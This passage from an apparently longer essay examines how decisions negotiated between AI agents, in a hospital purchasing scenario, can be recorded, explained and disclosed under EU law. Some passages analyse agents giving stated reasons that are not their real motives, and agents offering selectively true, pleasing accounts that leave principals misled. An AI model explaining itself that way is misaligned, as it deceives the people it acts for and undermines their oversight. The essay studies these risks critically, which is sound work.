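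Merging texts probably loses information in other ways too. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), every deliberation protocol cost more and gave worse results than a simple baseline. The researchers hypothesize that an agent that merges several drafts misses nuances, averages out their strengths and can prefer good style to correct content. According to *The Deliberative Illusion*, some compression is necessary, but the danger is losing caveats or counterevidence that change the meaning. A consolidating agent could reduce this risk by linking each sentence of its account to the message it is based on and listing the findings it left out.

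### What the record can prove

Suppose the hospital adopts the best of these ideas. Finance's agent signs a statement that it supports the new supplier because the supplier delivers on time, attaches the delivery record, and passes every check. The pharmacist can then establish that this agent made the statement, that the hospital had authorised it to negotiate, that nobody has altered the text, and that the deliveries were on time.

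She still can't tell whether the deliveries influenced the agent, and the experiments with planted hints and forced early answers give her good reason to doubt that they did. *JustAct* even expects agents to work backwards from the result they want to statements that would permit it. This is acceptable in a system for permissions, since people who apply for approval do the same. But the grounds an agent collects this way explain why its action was allowed, not why it wanted to act.

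Such grounds can still be part of the cause. Amy had long wanted the number but read it only after the hospital had authorised her, so the authorisation helps to explain when she read it. An engineer could check whether punctuality mattered to finance's agent by rerunning the decision with a worse delivery record, just as with an altered private note. The hospital could avoid this test by having the agents put forward arguments and a program compute the decision from them, as in *Jiminy*. The stated grounds would then determine the outcome, although an agent could still have hidden motives for its choice of arguments.

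Records also fail when nobody has all the parts. Under AP2, the merchant can supply the order mandate and the payment companies can supply the payment mandate, but only the customer's own agent can supply both. The specification doesn't cover how long anyone must keep the mandates, how to retrieve them, or what happens when one agent passes its task to another.

That last gap could easily affect the hospital. Suppose its agent hands the search for syringes to a purchasing company's agent, which negotiates with three suppliers. The hospital stores its limits and the final contract, the purchasing company stores the offers, and each supplier stores its agent's instructions. If the purchasing company deletes its messages after 30 days, the hospital can still prove that it authorised the contract, but it can't explain what happened to a cheaper offer.

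*JustAct* avoids part of this problem because each action includes the statements that support it. The hospital could similarly require the purchasing company's agent to attach the rejected offers to the final contract. If the offers are confidential, the agent could attach only their hashes. The pharmacist could then read an offer only if someone who had kept a copy agreed to show her, but she could use the hash to confirm that it was the original.

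## What can be disclosed, to whom, and what people understand

A hash lets the pharmacist check that a confidential offer is genuine without revealing its contents. To understand why the agents turned the offer down, she needs to know some of those contents, which the supplier may not want to disclose. Most explanations of joint decisions involve this conflict, because the outcome depends on what several parties want.

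### What a single number reveals

Suppose two agents set the time for a weekly meeting between the pharmacist and a nurse. For each person, a slot carries a penalty of 2 to the power of *d* points, where *d* is the number of hours between that slot and the one she prefers. The penalty is 1 point for her preferred hour, 2 for an hour earlier or later, and doubles with each further hour. The agents choose the hour with the lowest combined penalty. The pharmacist prefers 10 a.m., the agents choose noon, and she asks why.

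If the pharmacist is told that 10 a.m. would have given the nurse an 8-point penalty, the pharmacist can work out that the nurse's favourite hour is three hours away, at 7 a.m. or 1 p.m., because 8 is 2³. If nobody works at 7 a.m., the pharmacist can tell from this one number that the nurse prefers 1 p.m.

Giving only the totals doesn't prevent this. The total burden is 9 points at 10 a.m. and 6 at noon, and the pharmacist knows her own share is 1 and 4. She subtracts to find that the nurse's share is 8 and 2, and only 1 p.m. fits both numbers. Totals reveal less about each person in larger groups. If three other people have a combined burden of 12, their shares could be 8, 2 and 2, or 4 each. But then the total also hides whether one person bears most of the burden, which someone may want to know.

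The decision itself reveals something too. If the pharmacist knows the rule, the choice of noon already tells her that the nurse prefers 1, 2 or 3 p.m. An explanation is responsible only for what it adds to this:

| What the pharmacist learns | Hours the nurse might prefer |
|---|---|
| The agents chose noon | 1, 2 or 3 p.m. |
| 10 a.m. would cost the nurse at least 5 points more than noon | 1, 2 or 3 p.m. |
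| 10 a.m. would cost the nurse between 5 and 20 points | 1 or 2 p.m. |
| 10 a.m. would cost the nurse 8 points | 1 p.m. |

The explanation in the second row works surprisingly well because it justifies noon without revealing anything new about the nurse's preference. The pharmacist would save 3 points by moving the meeting to 10 a.m., so if the nurse would lose at least 5, the total must rise. However, the pharmacist can't tell whether her suggestion was worse by 3 points or by 21. Adding the full total would correct this in the short explanations that Rachmut and colleagues tested, but here it would reveal the nurse's hour.

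### A price limit that leaks over several deals

Leaks do more damage when the same parties will bargain again. Suppose a supplier's agent won't sell a box of syringes for less than €83, and the hospital's agent knows only that this limit lies somewhere between €70 and €102. Each month, the hospital's agent opens with an offer in the middle of the range that is still possible. The supplier's agent asks for more, and truthfully explains whether the offer was below its limit:

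| Month | Opening offer | Below the limit? | Limit must lie between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €86 | No | €70 and €86 |
| 2 | €78 | Yes | €78 and €86 |
| 3 | €82 | Yes | €82 and €86 |
| 4 | €84 | No | €82 and €84 |
| 5 | €83 | No | €82 and €83 |

Five harmless-looking answers from the supplier's agent have revealed the supplier's minimum price to within a euro. If the hospital would pay up to €103, an even split of the gain would set the price at €93. From the sixth month on, the hospital's agent can insist on €84, so the supplier gets €9 less per box because its agent explained itself honestly.

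A refusal without an explanation reveals less, because the agent might be bluffing or hoping for a better offer elsewhere. The supplier's agent could also give a true reason that doesn't depend on its limit, such as the price other hospitals pay. Limits change, so explaining a refusal a year later does less harm. With any of these methods, the agent has to consider what the other side has already learned, because the answers in the table give the limit away only in combination.

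Justifications based on bargaining principles require even more disclosure. To show that contract Q has the largest product of gains, someone has to reveal what each side gains from every contract and what it would have had without a deal. Agents that expect this have a reason to misreport those numbers from the start. If they do, the duty to explain makes the decision itself worse.

### The cost of saying less

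Researchers have paid little attention to withholding information when explaining group decisions. Suryanarayana and colleagues, in their survey of such explanations, note that the work they reviewed on justifying voting results reveals every ballot. They describe one exception in a related problem, where a committee sorts candidates by yes-or-no judgments. Belahcène and colleagues found a way to show that a result followed the agreed procedure while revealing as little as possible about the judgments.

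Another approach is to alter the numbers slightly. The survey describes a study of rent division in which researchers changed the values housemates had placed on the rooms, within an acceptable margin, before showing the figures to participants. But a change large enough to hide a preference can also make the decision look wrong. In the meeting example, changing the nurse's cost from 8 to 7 or 9 hides nothing, because 8 is the only possible cost within a point of either number. Changing it to 4 would hide her preference, but the total for 10 a.m. would then appear to be 5, less than the 6 for noon, and the pharmacist would conclude that the agents had made a mistake.

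Cryptography allows more precise disclosure. With a zero-knowledge proof, the agents could convince the pharmacist that 10 a.m. has a higher total without showing her either total. But the proof can't hide what that statement implies, and it doesn't show that the nurse's agent reported her costs honestly.

Withholding information can also make a fair decision look unfair. In another study in the survey, people who saw only their own result from a division judged it unfair, while those who saw everyone's preferences and results judged it fair. Protecting the nurse's privacy may therefore mean withholding the information that would have led the pharmacist to accept the decision.

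### Explanations designed to please

This raises the question of what the hospital is trying to achieve. Kraus and colleagues want explanations to increase user satisfaction. For systems that deal with the same people repeatedly, they suggest using reinforcement learning to improve the system's model of each user. Satisfaction is a defensible aim, since two teachers can't both have the same classroom hour, and a teacher who understands that she wasn't singled out may be happier for good reason. But a system that learns from satisfaction alone will favour whichever explanations calm people down.

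Experiments suggest that true explanations can have this calming effect. Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022), in *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction*, asked 465 people to imagine being one of 29 voters who ranked three brands of cereal. The researchers gave each participant a ranking, and paid a bonus that depended on which brand won. The winner was always the participant's second or third choice. The researchers announced the winner without revealing the voting rule, then gave participants either no explanation, up to three reasons written and selected by other people, or up to three reasons from a program.

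The program measured the candidates on six features, including first places, last places and head-to-head results. It discarded any feature on which another candidate did better than the winner. From the rest, it picked those on which the winner's lead was largest. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how satisfied they were and whether the winner was rightfully elected.

Both kinds of explanation closed 13 to 22% of the gap between the average rating without an explanation and a perfect 5. An average of 3, for example, would have risen to between 3.26 and 3.44. The effect was greater for people whose last choice had won. Only the program's reasons significantly reduced the share of participants who thought another brand should have won.

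The researchers used two of their four sets of ballots twice, with a different winner each time. When the brand with the most first places won, the program's explanation included that fact. When a rival won with the same ballots, the explanation could include that the rival had won its head-to-head comparisons, had the fewest last places and had the most support once second places counted too. This was all true, but it left out that another brand had more first places. The explanations raised ratings most for these rivals. For the brands with the most first places, they didn't improve satisfaction and improved acceptance only slightly, probably because people already find it natural for such brands to win.

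The experiment shows that a selection of true statements can make people more willing to accept an outcome, but not that they accept it for the right reasons. Participants never learned the voting rule, so they couldn't judge whether the outcome followed it, and no question tested their understanding.

### Films, restaurants and a test of understanding

Explanations can also draw on the negotiation. Villavicencio, Schiaffino and colleagues (2024), in *An approach for explaining group recommendations based on negotiation information*, built a system in which each member of a group has an agent that proposes films and makes concessions until the agents agree on one. The system explains how well the members' tastes match. It measures one person's affinity with another as the share of the other agent's proposals that the first person's agent accepted. If Ana's agent accepts 9 of Ben's 10 proposals,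 her affinity with him is 0.9. If Ben's agent accepts 2 of Ana's 6, his affinity with her is 0.33, and the system tells the group that he doesn't seem to like the same kind of films as she does.

Villavicencio and colleagues point out that this requires no access to private information. But the explanation discloses something about Ben's taste that he may never have told anyone. It may also be wrong, because an agent accepts any film that is at least as good for its user as its own current proposal. An agent that has already made several concessions will accept more films, whatever its user likes. At the extreme, an agent with too little information about its user to propose anything has to accept every proposal. The formula would give that person a perfect affinity with everyone, although the system also warns the group when it has too little information about someone.

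In the main study, 48 students formed 32 overlapping groups of three. About 73% found the explanations of individual films useful, but only 53% found them accurate. Even so, 69.4% said they would watch a recommended film based on the explanation, and 46.9% changed their ratings of the recommendations after reading the explanations. Villavicencio and colleagues count these changes as an advantage, but they describe no control group and didn't check whether the new ratings predicted what people would enjoy, so the changes could have been for the worse.

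Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, tested understanding directly in a randomised trial with 271 people. Participants saw how five imaginary friends, one of whom had different tastes from the rest, had rated ten restaurants, and which restaurant the system recommended. For each participant, the system used one of three rules:

- choose the restaurant with the highest total rating;
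- choose the restaurant whose lowest rating is highest;
- choose the restaurant with the most ratings above 3.

The study compared three conditions in equal proportions, with no explanation, a sentence of text, or the same sentence with a bar chart. Each participant then answered six questions, two each on what the system would recommend to a new group, which change would alter a recommendation, and whether a recommendation was correct. Participants also rated how well they thought they understood the system.

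Neither kind of explanation improved the answers or made people feel that they understood more. One reason may be that everyone, including people given no explanation, could see the ratings and work out the rule from them. Some of the sentences were also vague. The one for the second rule explained only that nobody in the group had a real problem with the restaurant, not how to choose between two restaurants that nobody minds.

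The rule itself did significantly affect both measures. An organisation that wants people to understand its agents' decisions may therefore achieve more by choosing a simpler rule than by writing a better explanation. This isn't possible when agents decide by free discussion, because there is no rule to simplify.

Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of fluent explanations in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, a community report by multi-agent systems researchers. They summarise research in which a fluent rationale may increase acceptance of a recommendation without identifying its real basis, and in which explanations don't consistently help people and AI systems do better together. They argue that designers should aim for people to rely on a system when it deserves it, rather than for maximum acceptance.

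An experiment could test whether explanations help people tell good decisions from bad ones by including some bad decisions. Suppose people accept 60% of the good decisions and 40% of the bad ones without explanations, and 80% and 60% with them. Acceptance has risen by 20 points for both, so people are no better at telling them apart. In the voting study, both increases would look like a success.

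### Two true accounts of one deal

An agent that tailors its explanations may tell different people different things about the same decision. The hospital and the supplier settled on contract Q, which gave the hospital a gain of 8 points and the supplier 4. The alternatives were P, with gains of 12 and 2, and R, with 5 each. The agent could tell the hospital's manager that Q gives the hospital 3 points more than R, the equal contract. It could tell the supplier's manager that Q gives her company twice as much as P, the contract the hospital wanted. Both statements are true, and each manager may believe that her side won.

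Such a difference is sometimes harmless. If one manager asks why the agents didn't choose R and the other asks why they didn't choose P, they need different answers. It becomes a problem when both ask the same question, such as what their side gave up. The hospital's manager should then hear that Q gave her 4 points fewer than P, and the supplier's manager that it gave her 1 point fewer than R. An agent that tries to please its principal has an incentive to leave this out. Mirsky and colleagues note that selective disclosure can change someone's decisions even if every disclosed fact is true. For example, the supplier's manager might renew the contract on the same terms because she never learned that R had been possible.

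The two managers are entitled to different information. The hospital's agent acts for the hospital, so it should be willing to show the hospital's manager its private notes and negotiating limits, but it has no such duty to the supplier. It would be reasonable to give both managers a common account of the procedure, the final terms and the main alternatives, and to give each a private supplement. Someone could test the two versions by asking whether either manager would change her mind about what had happened if she read the other's supplement.

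Such a comparison could itself leak information. If the managers pooled what they knew, each could learn how much the other side had gained. An independent person could read both versions and make the comparison instead. EU law uses a similar solution for trade secrets.

### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with them, if a law authorises it, or if they have explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, they can still ask for a human to intervene, express their view and contest the decision. For any decision of the kind Article 22 describes, Article 15(1)(h) entitles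 them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

The Court of Justice held in its February 2025 ruling on the Austrian phone customer, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), that Article 15(1)(h) requires an intelligible explanation of the procedure actually applied. A company that thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data can't simply refuse to give one. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law can't bypass this weighing with a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

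The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on output from a high-risk AI system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's text of *Article 86*, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, must provide them. The right covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

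Article 86 is broader than the GDPR in that it also covers decisions in which a person took part. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that these restrictions may limit Article 86's practical effect.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, although the postponement of related requirements makes this date less clear. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general date of 2 August 2026 didn't change.

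The right to an explanation under Article 86 probably already applies, although the text doesn't settle the point. A company could object that Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections, so no system on the list is legally high-risk until December 2027. But Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, and the regulation delays those sections because standards and authorities are missing, and a company hardly needs either to explain a decision. The regulation also describes a grace period for high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant rules apply, as long as their design doesn't change significantly. If this period covers Article 86, people may have no right to an explanation of decisions made with many older systems, even after 2027.

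### When the agents have different owners

These rules assume that one organisation decides about one person. Suppose instead that a hospital's agent and a staffing company's agent negotiate which nurses will work at the hospital for the next six months. The staffing company's agent gives up one nurse's placement in return for a higher hourly rate for the others. That nurse loses six months of work and asks why.

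The effect on her is probably significant enough for Article 22 of the GDPR, but the article wouldn't apply if a manager genuinely reviewed the deal, because the decision would then not be solely automated. If nobody reviewed it, she has to find out whom to ask for an explanation. Companies that jointly determine why and how they process personal data are joint controllers, and she could turn to either. But two companies that bargain against each other may say that each processed her data for its own purposes, and each would then have to explain only its own part.

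An earlier ruling may help her. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A company therefore can't always avoid its duties by leaving the last step to someone else. But a credit score passes only from the agency to the lender, while each offer in a negotiation responds to the one before. It is unclear which company made the decision when neither agent could have reached it alone.

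It is also unclear how much of the negotiation counts as "the logic involved". The Austrian customer was refused because of a profile of her own data, whereas the nurse lost her placement because of a trade, and the rate the company wanted for her colleagues isn't data about her. The company might correctly explain how its agent used her qualifications and availability without mentioning the trade. The court insisted on an explanation of the procedure actually applied, which suggests that this wouldn't be enough, but the court wasn't considering a bargain.

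The procedure for trade secrets suits this case better than the rest of the law. The staffing company won't want to reveal the lowest rate it would have accepted, least of all to someone who works alongside the hospital's staff. An authority could read the records and decide that the nurse should learn only that the company gave up her placement to get better pay for others. That would tell her why she lost the placement without revealing the rate. But the authority would need complete records from both companies, including the agents' private notes.

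Article 86 probably covers the nurse's case, because Annex III includes systems for recruiting people and for some decisions about their work. But the article doesn't specify how it applies when two deployers make a decision together using two AI systems. The hospital might tell her that it accepted the staffing company's proposed list of nurses, and the staffing company might tell her that the hospital's budget couldn't cover everyone at the new rate. Each would have described a main element of the decision, but she still wouldn't know that someone had traded her placement away. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes the general problem as distributed causation, in which no single actor controls every step leading to a harm.

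The parties in the syringe case have even less protection. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so a rejected supplier can't use it to learn why the agents preferred a competitor. Buying syringes isn't on the Annex III list, and having to rearrange a cold room is unlikely to count as a significant effect on the pharmacist. Their best chance of an explanation is a contract. Before the agents negotiate, the hospital and its suppliers could agree on which of them will answer questions about the result, which records both sides must keep, and who may read the confidential parts.
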